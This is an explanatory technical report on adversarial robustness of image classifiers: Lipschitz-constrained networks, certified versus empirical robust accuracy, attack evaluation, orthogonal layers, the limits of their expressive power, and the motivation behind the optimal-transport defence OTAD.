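# Optimal-transport regularisation for Lipschitz-continuous, adversarially robust neural networks, and its trade-off with expressive power

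## Adversarial examples, robust accuracy and the idea of optimal transport

Optimal-transport regularisation adds a penalty to a neural network's training loss for how far the network moves its data. Optimal transport is the branch of mathematics that studies the most efficient way to move one distribution of points onto another. Researchers use this regularisation to build classifiers that keep the same answer when someone slightly alters the input to fool them.

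The direct way to get that kind of stability is to bound a network's Lipschitz constant, the smallest number $L$ such that the output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in the input. If this constant is known and small, we can prove that small changes to the input cannot alter the prediction. Networks built this way have been less accurate than unconstrained ones, and optimal transport is one of the tools used to recover the lost accuracy. Gai, Wang and Zhang (2024) based a whole defence on it, called Optimal Transport induced Adversarial Defense (*OTAD*).

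### Small changes that alter the answer

A classifier scores each possible class and picks the one with the highest score. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately changed slightly so that the classifier picks a wrong class. The usual illustration, which *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) also uses, pairs a picture of a panda that a network labels correctly with a second picture that people can't tell apart from the first but that the network labels differently.

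Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took correctly classified images and used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change that would produce a chosen label. They found a change that was hard to see for every network and sample they studied, including a set of pictures in which the network labelled every altered image an ostrich.

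They also compared adversarial changes with random noise on images of handwritten digits. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, yet about half were still classified correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero on the networks they were designed for. Testing a network with random noise is therefore a poor way to estimate its worst-case accuracy.

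To make "very little" precise, researchers fix a perturbation budget $\epsilon$ and a norm, which measures the size of a change. The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each coordinate. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change in any single coordinate. An altered input $x'$ is an adversarial example for $x$ if $\|x'-x\| \le \epsilon$ and the classifier gets $x'$ wrong.

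Most of the experiments in this field use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, three colour values for each of its 32 by 32 pixels. Each number takes one of 256 levels, and researchers usually rescale them to run from 0 to 1. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the public leaderboard for robust classifiers, sets the CIFAR-10 budgets at 0.5 in $\ell_2$ and 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$. Work on certified networks often uses a smaller $\ell_2$ budget, 36/255 or about 0.14. As *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) explains, an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.0 allows a change of 255 levels in one pixel, or of 8 levels in a thousand pixels. The same arithmetic for the CIFAR-10 budgets gives the following changes, in levels out of 255.

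| Budget | All spent on one value | Spread over 100 values | Spread over all 3,072 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$, 36/255 | 36 | 3.6 | 0.65 |
| $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 127.5 | 12.75 | 2.3 |
| $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

An attacker who uses the full $\ell_\infty$ budget on every value moves the image by about 1.74 in $\ell_2$, more than three times the larger $\ell_2$ budget and about twelve times the smaller one. A robustness figure therefore means very little without its norm and budget. Croce and colleagues add that resistance to norm-bounded changes is necessary for robustness but not sufficient, since an attacker might also rotate the image or shift its colours.

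### Adversarial training and other defences

The best-known defence is to train on adversarial examples. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did so early on and reduced the test error of a digit classifier. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the idea its standard form, as one optimisation problem inside another:

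$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $x$ for an input with correct label $y$, $\delta$ for the perturbation, and $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss, which grows as the network's scores fit the correct label less well. In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the perturbation within the budget that gives the largest loss, while in the outer problem the trainer looks for weights that keep the average of these largest losses low.

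If anyone could solve the inner problem exactly, a low enough maximum loss would guarantee that no perturbation within the budget fools the network. Nobody can at any useful scale, because the loss as a function of $\delta$ has many separate peaks, and a search that climbs one may miss a higher one. For several test images, Mądry and colleagues started the search from 100,000 random points within the budget, and the peaks they reached were of nearly equal height, with no extreme outliers. This is good evidence that a higher peak is hard to find by following gradients, but, as they acknowledge, it does not show that there is none.

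Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Reducing this bound does not limit the worst-case loss itself, so even successful training does not prove that a network is robust.

Randomised smoothing, another defence, replaces a classifier's answer with the majority vote of its answers on many noisy copies of the input. Cohen and colleagues proved that the winner of the vote cannot change within an $\ell_2$ radius that grows with the noise level and the size of the majority. Sampling can only estimate the vote, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than with certainty, and each prediction takes many passes through the network.

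Purification cleans the input before it reaches an ordinary classifier. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) add enough noise to mask the perturbation, then recover a clean image with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise. The method doesn't require retraining the classifier or making assumptions about the attack, but an attacker who knows about the cleaning step can compute gradients through it too.

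### True, empirical and certified robust accuracy

A classifier's true robust accuracy at a budget $\epsilon$ is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly under every perturbation of size at most $\epsilon$. Croce and colleagues note that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so in practice people bound it from above and below.

Empirical robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly after the attacks tried so far, which makes it an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Proofs give a lower bound. A certified radius is a distance within which a proof shows that the prediction cannot change, and certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least $\epsilon$. For a Lipschitz network, the radius takes little extra computation, because it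 follows from the Lipschitz constant and the difference between the two highest class scores.

Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, write the relation between the three as

$$\text{certified} \;\le\; \text{true} \;\le\; \text{empirical}.$$

If a proof rules out every adversarial perturbation within $\epsilon$ for a correctly classified image, that image counts towards true robust accuracy. Any image that counts towards true robust accuracy also counts towards empirical robust accuracy, because no attack within the budget can change its classification. Neither implication holds in reverse, because the available proof may be too weak to show that an image is safe, and the attacks in the test may miss a perturbation that would change the classification.

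Suppose a test has 1,000 images, certificates prove that 600 correct predictions are robust, and the network still classifies 750 images correctly under attack. True robust accuracy then lies between 60% and 75%. A better proof technique can raise the lower bound, and a better attack can reduce the upper bound, without any change to the network.

Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack bracket the true robust accuracy only when both are measured on the same network, with the same norm and budget. A certified accuracy at 36/255 therefore can't be combined with an attack result at 0.5. A certificate shows only that a prediction is stable. Brau and colleagues stress that a confidently wrong prediction can also be certified, so certified accuracy counts a certified prediction only if it is correct.

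### What the attacks measure

The reliability of an empirical robust accuracy figure depends on the attack used to measure it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) changes the input step by step in the direction that raises the loss, and projects the result back whenever it leaves the perturbation budget. Accuracy under PGD measures resistance to an attacker who can follow the network's gradients, and it can overstate robustness when those gradients are uninformative or the step size is poorly chosen.

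In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) responded to those failures with AutoAttack, which combines two self-adjusting versions of PGD with two attacks of other kinds and measures the accuracy that remains after all four. They ran it on more than 50 published models. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported in all but two cases, and by more than 10% for 13 models. These results are reason enough to distrust a robustness claim that rests on PGD alone.

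Square Attack, one of the four components, is also used by itself. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) presents it as a random search that alters square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help the attack. The search uses only the classifier's output scores, so it measures resistance to an attacker without access to gradients, and missing or misleading gradients do not affect it.

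Some defences contain a step with no useful gradient. To attack these, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, devised Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which runs the defence unchanged but computes gradients through a smooth substitute for that step. BPDA measures how much of a defence's apparent strength comes merely from hiding the gradient, which was often nearly all of it. Of nine defences from one 2018 conference that claimed no proof of robustness, seven depended on unusable gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of those completely and the seventh in part.

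The basic version of OTAD solves an optimisation problem for every input it classifies. RobustBench excludes defences of this type because no standard test is known to work reliably on them.

### Residual networks and the cost of transport

The link between neural networks and transport runs through one common architecture. A residual network is a chain of blocks in which each block adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. If $x^{k-1}$ goes into block $k$, then

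$$x^k = x^{k-1} + R_k(x^{k-1})$$

comes out, where $R_k$ is a small network inside the block. When the dimension stays the same from block to block, one can regard the input as a point in space and $R_k(x^{k-1})$ as the step that block $k$ makes it take. The whole network then carries a cloud of data points to a cloud of features, from which a last layer reads off the classes. Many different sets of movements would end in features that are equally easy to classify. Some are direct and others wasteful, and optimal transport provides a way to compare them.

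Suppose two points on a line, at 0 and 1, must move to 2 and 3, and either point can go to either destination. Let the cost of a move be the square of its length. Sending 0 to 2 and 1 to 3 costs $2^2 + 2^2 = 8$. Sending 0 to 3 and 1 to 2 makes the paths cross and costs $3^2 + 1^2 = 10$. In general, for starting points $a < b$ and destinations $c < d$, crossing costs $2(b-a)(d-c)$ more than keeping the order, a difference of 2 in this example.

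This result depends on squaring the distance. With plain distance as the cost, the two pairings tie at $2 + 2 = 3 + 1 = 4$, while squared cost selects the orderly one. This is why methods designed to produce a well-behaved map use squared cost.

The Wasserstein distance turns the least cost into a distance between distributions. For two distributions $\mu$ and $\nu$, the version with squared cost is

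$$W_2(\mu,\nu) = \Big( \inf_{\pi} \int \|x-y\|^2 \, d\pi(x,y) \Big)^{1/2},$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all plans for moving $\mu$ onto $\nu$, and a plan states how much mass goes from each place $x$ to each place $y$. A plan may split the mass at a single point between several destinations. If the cheapest plan never does so, it amounts to a function from starting points to destinations, and that function is the optimal transport map. The version written $W_1$ uses plain distance and needs no square root. In the example, with half of the mass on each point, the least average squared cost is 4, so $W_2 = 2$. $W_1$ is also 2, as one would expect when the cheapest movement shifts everything by two.

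### The claim that motivates OTAD

Gai and colleagues present robust classification as a choice between two flawed methods. Adversarial training protects against particular attacks but fails against stronger ones. Lipschitz networks offer guarantees that also cover unknown attacks, but they are not expressive enough to be accurate, even on CIFAR-10. An optimal transport map seems to avoid this choice because, under certain conditions, it is Lipschitz near a given input even if training does not enforce this.

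Adversarial training does not prove that a network is robust, and Athalye and colleagues note that training against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations gives only limited protection under other norms. But it has not collapsed as many other defences did. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the same tests that reduced several other defences to zero or close to it. The top CIFAR-10 entry that Croce and colleagues list, also an adversarially trained network, scored 66.58% under AutoAttack and 66.56% under the most damaging evaluation then known.

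The second half conflates two different problems. Expressive power concerns which functions a class of networks can represent, whereas low accuracy on CIFAR-10 may only mean that training fails to find a good one. Gai and colleagues themselves point to the training problem when they suggest that strict constraints during training may make it harder to find a better Lipschitz function.

The report first explains what a Lipschitz constant can be used to prove and what Lipschitz networks can and cannot represent. It then describes two earlier uses of transport, one as a training loss and one as a model of shifted data. The reasoning behind OTAD divides into three questions: when an optimal transport map is Lipschitz, whether training makes a residual network follow such a map, and whether convex interpolation can extend the map to new inputs. The answers to these questions are needed to judge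 OTAD and to compare its results with those of adversarial training and current certified networks.

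## The Lipschitz constant as a guarantee of robustness

A function $f$ is Lipschitz if some number $L$ satisfies

$$\|f(x)-f(x')\| \le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

for every pair of inputs $x$ and $x'$. A classifier's final answer can't satisfy this condition, because it jumps from one class to another at a decision boundary. As Brau and colleagues explain, a "Lipschitz classifier" is one whose class scores are a Lipschitz function of the input.

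### Global constants, local constants and gradients

A global Lipschitz constant holds for all possible inputs, while a local one holds only for inputs in some region, usually a ball around one data point. The local constant is never larger than the global one and may be much smaller, so it can give a stronger robustness guarantee. But it has to be computed for every input, whereas the global constant is computed once for the whole network.

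For a smooth function, the Lipschitz constant over a ball or the whole space equals the largest gradient norm there. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, apply the same rule to networks with kinks, such as those that use the ReLU function $\max(0,x)$, by leaving out the kinks. A small gradient at a data point therefore does not bound the constant over the ball around it.

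Take a classifier with one input, whose margin is

$$g(x) = 1 - 100\,\max(0,\; x - 0.01).$$

At $x = 0$ the gradient is zero and the margin is 1, but the margin starts to fall at $x = 0.01$ and reaches zero at $x = 0.02$. The local Lipschitz constant of $g$ is 0 on the ball of radius 0.01 around zero and 100 on any larger ball. A local constant therefore cannot certify a radius larger than that of the ball on which it holds.

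Checking more data points doesn't close this gap, because evaluating a network on finitely many samples gives only a lower bound on its Lipschitz constant (*Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, 2023).

The largest gradient at the data points can be well below a network's Lipschitz constant. Scaman and Virmaux trained a ten-layer ReLU network on 15,000 points in the plane, where a fine grid can cover the whole input space. The data points gave a lower bound of 10.04 on the Lipschitz constant, but the grid search found a gradient with norm 17.1. Dividing the margin by 10.04 instead of 17.1 would inflate any certified radius by 70%. A training method that only makes gradients small at the data therefore does not provide a certificate by itself.

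### From a margin to a certified radius

Suppose the score function $F$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ in the $\ell_2$ norm, class $y$ wins at the input $x$, and $j$ is any other class. An attacker who adds $\delta$ to the input has to close the gap $F_y - F_j$. Let $e_y - e_j$ be the vector with 1 in position $y$, $-1$ in position $j$ and 0 elsewhere. The gap is the inner product of this vector with the scores, so the attack changes it by

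$$\big|\langle e_y - e_j,\; F(x+\delta) - F(x)\rangle\big| \;\le\; \|e_y - e_j\|\,\|F(x+\delta)-F(x)\| \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,L\,\|\delta\|.$$

The first inequality is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, and the second is the Lipschitz condition. The square root of 2 is the length of a vector whose only non-zero entries are 1 and $-1$. It reflects the attacker's cheapest option, which is to lower the winning score and raise its rival by equal amounts. As long as $\sqrt{2}L\|\delta\|$ is smaller than the gap to every other class, $y$ still wins. The runner-up has the smallest gap, so

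$$\text{certified radius} = \frac{\text{margin}}{L\sqrt{2}}.$$

With a margin of 0.5, the radius is 0.354 at $L = 1$ and only 0.035 at $L = 10$. To certify the usual budget of 36/255, a network with $L = 1$ needs a margin of about 0.2. Multiplying all the scores by ten leaves the radius unchanged, because the margin and the constant grow together. For a general $\ell_p$ norm, *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) uses $2^{1-1/p}$ in place of $\sqrt{2}$. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm this factor is 2, since an attacker can then move both scores by the full amount that $L$ allows.

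The certificate is conservative because it allows for every change of length $L\|\delta\|$ in the scores, although, as Massena and colleagues note, many of these changes correspond to no input within the budget. Bounding each difference between scores directly can give a larger certified radius. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) includes a certificate of this kind, which uses the differences between the last layer's weight vectors. Suppose those vectors are $(1, 0)$ for the winner and $(0.6, 0.8)$ for its only rival, and everything before the last layer has Lipschitz constant 1. The last layer has constant 1.265, so the general formula divides the margin by $\sqrt{2} \times 1.265 \approx 1.79$. The direct bound divides it by the length of the difference between the vectors, 0.894, and so certifies twice the radius.

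Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. ResNet-56, an ordinary 56-layer residual network, has a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation of about 0.07, half of the 36/255 budget, reduces it to zero. The margin therefore falls by about 146 per unit of distance on average, so the network's Lipschitz constant must be at least 100. A 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image, which by the formula corresponds to a margin of only 0.34. One image can't establish how the networks compare on average, but it does show why a large margin is not evidence of robustness when the Lipschitz constant is unknown.

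Once the Lipschitz constant is known, certifying an input takes one pass through the network. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021), which introduced the Lipschitz-based method GloRo, contrasts this with randomised smoothing, where certifying one input can take as many as 100,000 noisy samples and researchers typically accept an error rate of around 0.1%.

### Why the constant of a trained network is hard to find

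The usual way to bound a network's constant is to multiply the constants of its layers. If one layer increases a distance at most threefold and the next at most twofold, the two together increase it at most sixfold. The constant of a linear layer $x \mapsto Wx + b$ is the spectral norm of $W$, the largest factor by which $W$ lengthens any vector. ReLU never increases a distance, so its constant is 1. The bound for a plain chain of such layers is therefore the product of the spectral norms of the weight matrices.

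This bound is always valid, but it assumes that the worst case of every layer happens at once. Consider

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 10 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose two matrices each have spectral norm 10 and their product is the identity. Multiplying their norms gives a Lipschitz bound of 100, although the true constant is 1. In a deep network, these overestimates multiply across layers. For Scaman and Virmaux's ten-layer network, the product bound was 19,248, more than 1,100 times the 17.1 found by grid search. A refined method that considers neighbouring layers in pairs reduced the bound to 2,463, still 144 times the grid-search value.

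*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls the product arguably the most popular bound for large networks, and says it is loose partly because it ignores the shape of the activation function. For example, the product doesn't use the fact that ReLU has slope 0 or 1.

Computing the exact constant would avoid the problem, but the number of cases is enormous. Each ReLU is either on or off at a given input, and each on-off pattern gives a different linear map. With 100 ReLUs there are up to $2^{100}$ patterns, about $10^{30}$. Cleverer methods can skip some of them, but Scaman and Virmaux proved that the problem is NP-hard even for a two-layer network, by showing that a method for solving it could also maximise a convex quadratic function over a hypercube, which is known to be NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can therefore solve every case in time polynomial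 in the size of the network.

For AlexNet, an early image classifier, their product bound was 36 million. With that constant, even a margin of 10 gives a certified radius of only 0.0000002. They did not settle how much of this is overestimation. But even a better estimate could not certify a large radius for a network like the ResNet-56 above, because its prediction changes within a short distance.

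### Building the bound into the layers

The alternative is to design every layer so that its constant is at most 1. The product is then at most 1 too, and nobody needs to estimate anything after training. Orthogonal matrices, which satisfy $W^\top W = I$, are the natural choice for the linear layers because they preserve length exactly:

$$\|Wx\|^2 = x^\top W^\top W x = \|x\|^2.$$

Orthogonal layers also remove the main source of looseness in the product bound. An orthogonal matrix stretches no direction more than another, so successive layers cannot have misaligned directions of greatest stretch. Brau and colleagues group the methods by whether they impose the constraint in the loss, the layer or the optimiser.

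Parseval networks, an early design, add a multiple of $\|W^\top W - I\|_F^2$, the sum of the squared entries of $W^\top W - I$, to the training loss. This penalty is zero only when $W$ is orthogonal. With the right step size, one gradient step on the penalty alone changes each singular value $s$ of $W$ (the factors by which $W$ stretches its principal directions) to $s(3-s^2)/2$. Convergence is fast: a singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.975 and 0.999 in four steps. But the classification loss moves the weights away from orthogonality again, and in practice there is time for only a few correcting steps after each update. The matrices end up close to orthogonal, which is not quite enough for a proof that assumes $L = 1$. If each of 50 layers had a norm of 1.01, the product of the norms would be 1.64.

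**A parameterisation of the layer.** Here the optimiser adjusts an unrestricted matrix $\theta$, and a fixed formula converts $\theta$ into a weight matrix of norm at most 1. One such formula uses the matrix exponential. Take $A = \theta - \theta^\top$, which is skew-symmetric, meaning that $A^\top = -A$, and set

$$W = \exp(A) = I + A + \tfrac{1}{2}A^2 + \tfrac{1}{6}A^3 + \cdots$$

Transposing the series term by term gives $W^\top = \exp(-A)$, which is the inverse of $\exp(A)$. Hence $W^\top W = I$, whatever $\theta$ was. For example,

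$$\theta = \begin{pmatrix} 0.3 & 1.2 \\ 0.2 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.540 & 0.841 \\ -0.841 & 0.540 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The entries of $W$ are the cosine and sine of 1, so $W$ rotates the plane by one radian. It sends the vector $(3, 4)$ to $(4.987, -0.363)$, and both have length 5.

A computer has to truncate the series. Stopping after the squared term would give a matrix that stretches every vector by a factor of 1.118, so an implementation must keep enough terms or account for the error. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) describes the Cayley transform alongside the exponential. The transform needs no series. It computes $(I+\tfrac{1}{2}A)(I-\tfrac{1}{2}A)^{-1}$, which turns the same $A$ into an exactly orthogonal matrix with entries 0.6 and 0.8 in place of the cosine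 and sine. However, it requires a matrix inverse and cannot produce orthogonal matrices that have $-1$ as an eigenvalue.

For ordinary linear layers, a user can compute $W$ once after training and store it, so classification takes no longer than usual. Convolutional layers, which apply one small filter across the whole image, are harder to run efficiently. One method applies the exponential series to each input, so classification slows down as it keeps more terms. Others work on the image's frequencies, which requires a Fourier transform and its inverse in every layer.

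**Optimisation on the orthogonal matrices.** The third approach starts with orthogonal weights and changes the update rule so that they remain orthogonal. An ordinary gradient step would leave the set of orthogonal matrices, so the optimiser removes the part of the gradient that points out of the set. This leaves a direction $G$ for which $W^\top G$ is skew-symmetric. The optimiser then replaces $W$ with $W\exp(-\alpha W^\top G)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size. The exponential is orthogonal by the argument above, so its product with $W$ is orthogonal too. Brau and colleagues know of no update of this kind that works directly on convolutional filters. LipNeXt, a recent large network, uses orthogonal matrices and shifts of the image instead of convolutional filters.

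Residual networks need extra care whichever method is used. A block that outputs $x + R(x)$ can have a constant as large as 1 plus the constant of $R$. If $R$ is 1-Lipschitz, the bound for a block is 2, and for ten blocks it is 1,024. Some layers avoid this by choosing the correction so that it cannot add to the input's length. One of them, called CPL, computes

$$x - \frac{2}{\|\theta\|^2}\,\theta^\top \sigma(\theta x + b),$$

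where $\sigma$ is ReLU and $\|\theta\|$ is the spectral norm. Wherever the derivative exists, it equals the identity minus a symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 2. Its own eigenvalues therefore lie between $-1$ and 1, and the whole block is 1-Lipschitz.

### Why attention has no global bound

These constructions cover linear layers, convolutions and the common activation functions, but not the attention layers in transformers, the architecture behind current language models. An attention layer takes a sequence of vectors called tokens and, for each one, outputs a weighted average of all the tokens after a linear map. The weights depend on the dot products between tokens. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) that this operation is not Lipschitz in any $\ell_p$ norm.

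Their argument can be followed with three tokens that are single numbers, $0$, $r$ and $-r$, in a layer whose learned weights all equal 1. The dot products of the first token with all three are zero, so it gives each of them the same weight. If the first token moves slightly from 0 to $t$, its dot products with the others become $tr$ and $-tr$, and the weights shift towards $r$. The rate at which its output changes at $t = 0$ is

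$$\frac{1 + 2r^2}{3},$$

which is 1 for $r = 1$, 67 for $r = 10$ and 6,667 for $r = 100$. The further apart the other tokens are, the more sensitive the first one becomes, and no finite $L$ covers every case.

Attention has a finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs are confined to a ball of fixed radius. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that this is little restriction in practice because real inputs are bounded. Pixel values are bounded, so a certificate for an image transformer is possible in principle, but the constant grows with the radius of the ball. Replacing the dot product with a negative squared distance can also make attention Lipschitz, but the bound gets worse as the sequence gets longer. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified as robust at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

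### How certificates fail

Certified accuracy counts only correct predictions, but in deployment users don't have the correct label and cannot tell from the certified radius whether a prediction is wrong. In the extreme case, a classifier that ignores its input has a Lipschitz constant of 0 and an unlimited certified radius everywhere. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* warns that demanding too much robustness in its own method can make a constant function the best solution.

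An error in $L$ is worse, because it makes the certificate false. The radius is inversely proportional to $L$, so an estimate that is too low gives a radius that is too large. Power iteration, the standard way to estimate a spectral norm, produces such underestimates. It repeatedly multiplies a random vector by $W^\top W$, which turns the vector towards the direction that $W$ stretches most, and then measures how much $W$ stretches it. The measured stretch is too small until the vector is perfectly aligned with that direction. For a matrix that stretches one axis by 1 and the other by 0.9, five steps from a vector midway between the axes give an estimate of 0.990, when the true norm is 1. Ten layers with the same error would inflate the radius by about 11%.

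Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, showed that problems of this sort can be exploited. They examined the published code of GloRo and found three flaws:

- The code added a small constant during power iteration to avoid dividing by zero. For layers with very small weights, this made the estimated norm far too low.
- When all the class scores were equal, the code certified the prediction at any radius, although the margin was zero. An attacker who knows the network can search for inputs that produce such ties.
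- Rounding could make the computed Lipschitz constant of a network with tiny weights exactly zero.

Tobler and colleagues exploited the flaw in power iteration by training an ordinary network on the MNIST handwritten digits, then repeatedly halving the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubling those of the last. This rescaling leaves the network's behaviour essentially unchanged. The certifier reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.58, but they found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, all of which the certifier had declared robust. True robust accuracy was therefore at most 13.2%, so the certified accuracy, which should have been a lower bound, was more than seven times too high.

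Their own certifier replaces power iteration with Gram iteration, which approaches the spectral norm from above. For the matrix with stretches 1 and 0.9, its successive estimates are 1.345, 1.134 and 1.046, so stopping early makes the radius too small instead of too large. They wrote the program in Dafny, a language that checks a program against a mathematical specification, and used exact fractions. On a small CIFAR-10 network, the verified program gave a certified accuracy of 35.95% at a radius of 0.141, only 0.22 percentage points below the unverified code. Computing the Lipschitz bounds took 19 hours, but this happens only once per network.

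The network itself still runs in floating-point arithmetic, where every operation rounds its result. Rounding breaks the Lipschitz condition. If a program rounds to the nearest hundredth, the inputs 0.00499 and 0.00501 become 0.00 and 0.01, so a difference of 0.00002 grows 500 times. Real rounding steps are far smaller, but *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) shows that they can still invalidate conservative certificates. It gives counterexamples to certificates from a formally verified certifier that itself computed in exact arithmetic. It also shows that an adversary who controls the weights can obtain false certificates for ordinary test images at standard perturbation budgets.

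Murray's remedy keeps the Lipschitz constant of the ideal network and separately bounds how much the rounded scores can differ from the ideal ones anywhere in the ball. In simplified form, if no score differs by more than $\eta$, a computed margin above $\sqrt{2}L\epsilon + 4\eta$ is enough to certify the budget $\epsilon$. The $4\eta$ is needed because rounding can change the gap between two scores by up to $2\eta$ at the original input and another $2\eta$ at the altered one. The method also has to rule out overflow, where a number becomes too large for the computer to represent. It loses relatively few of the certificates that exact arithmetic would give, and measurements made before deployment recover many of the lost ones.

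## What it means to say that Lipschitz networks lack expressive power

The complaint of Gai and colleagues that Lipschitz networks "lack sufficient expressive power" can mean four different things:

- Functions with a small Lipschitz constant cannot have complicated decision boundaries.
- The layers that keep the constant small cannot represent every function that has a small constant.
- Real classification problems have no accurate Lipschitz solution.
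- An accurate Lipschitz solution exists but needs too many parameters or too many training examples.

A suitable function may exist even though no available layer can represent it. Even if some layers could represent it, they might need an impractical number of weights.

### Decision boundaries of 1-Lipschitz functions

Dividing all the class scores of a trained network $g$ by its Lipschitz constant $L$ gives a network $f = g/L$ with Lipschitz constant 1. The highest score stays the highest, so $f$ and $g$ predict the same class for every input. They therefore have the same accuracy, and the same perturbations fool both. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) uses this rescaling argument against the belief that 1-Lipschitz networks are inherently worse classifiers.

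The rescaling argument is correct, but rescaling does not make a network more robust. Dividing the scores by $L$ also divides the margin by $L$, so the certified radius does not change. Rescaling also requires a value for $L$. An upper bound is safe, but the product bounds of ordinary networks are usually too large to leave a useful margin.

Béthune and colleagues also prove, without starting from an existing network, that a 1-Lipschitz function can represent any decision boundary between two classes. Let $f(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. This signed distance function is 1-Lipschitz. For two points on the same side, the triangle inequality shows that their distances to the boundary differ by at most the distance between them. For two points on opposite sides, the straight line between them crosses the boundary, so their distances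 to it add up to at most the length of that line. The Lipschitz constraint therefore limits how steeply the score rises away from the boundary, but not how jagged the boundary is.

Among all scores with a given boundary, the signed distance also gives the largest certificates. When the sign of a single score decides the class, the certified radius of a 1-Lipschitz network is $|f(x)|$. For the signed distance, $|f(x)|$ is the exact distance to the boundary, so the certificate equals the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation, as Brau and colleagues point out.

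If the two classes lie at least $\epsilon$ apart, we can place the boundary halfway between them, so that $|f(x)| \ge \epsilon/2$ at every data point. A network that approximates $f$ with an error below $\epsilon/2$ then has the correct sign at each of these points. Separated classes therefore allow zero classification error, provided that 1-Lipschitz networks can approximate $f$.

Béthune and colleagues tested this on a difficult shape, the fourth stage of the Koch snowflake, a curve built by repeatedly adding smaller triangles to its edges. They trained a small 1-Lipschitz network on the signed distance to the curve at each of an image's 160,000 pixels until the average absolute error fell below 1, and the network reproduced the sharp outline. This shows that the network can represent such a boundary when given the correct distances as training targets, but ordinary training on class labels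 might not find it.

In regression, the 1-Lipschitz constraint limits which targets a network can fit. Suppose the target is $2x$ on the interval from $-1$ to 1. The target rises by 4 across the interval, while a 1-Lipschitz function can rise by at most 2, so the function must be wrong by at least 1 at one of the ends. Fitting a scaled-down target such as $x$ doesn't help, because regression requires the output value itself to be right. The solution is to allow a larger Lipschitz constant. If the target has Lipschitz constant $K$, the constraint no longer prevents a fit once the output of the 1-Lipschitz network is multiplied by $K$.

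### Functions that the layers can represent

The rescaled network $g/L$ is a 1-Lipschitz function, but its individual layers need not be 1-Lipschitz, so methods that constrain every layer might be unable to represent it. Huster, Chiang and Chadha raised this objection in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018). They proved that ReLU networks whose weight matrices satisfy an $\ell_\infty$ norm constraint cannot approximate even the absolute value function. They suggested that such limits might keep Lipschitz-based defences from working on harder problems.

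*Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) identifies the cause and proves a similar result for matrices with spectral norm at most 1. To compute the gradient of a network's output, we go backwards through the layers, multiplying the gradient by each weight matrix and, at each ReLU, multiplying one component by 1 if the unit is on and by 0 if it is off. None of these steps can make the gradient longer. If the final gradient has length 1, every step must therefore have preserved its length, so no unit that carries part of the gradient can be off. If this holds at almost every input, the ReLUs have no effect and the network is linear. These networks therefore can't represent the absolute value function, which has slope 1 or $-1$ everywhere except at zero but is not linear.

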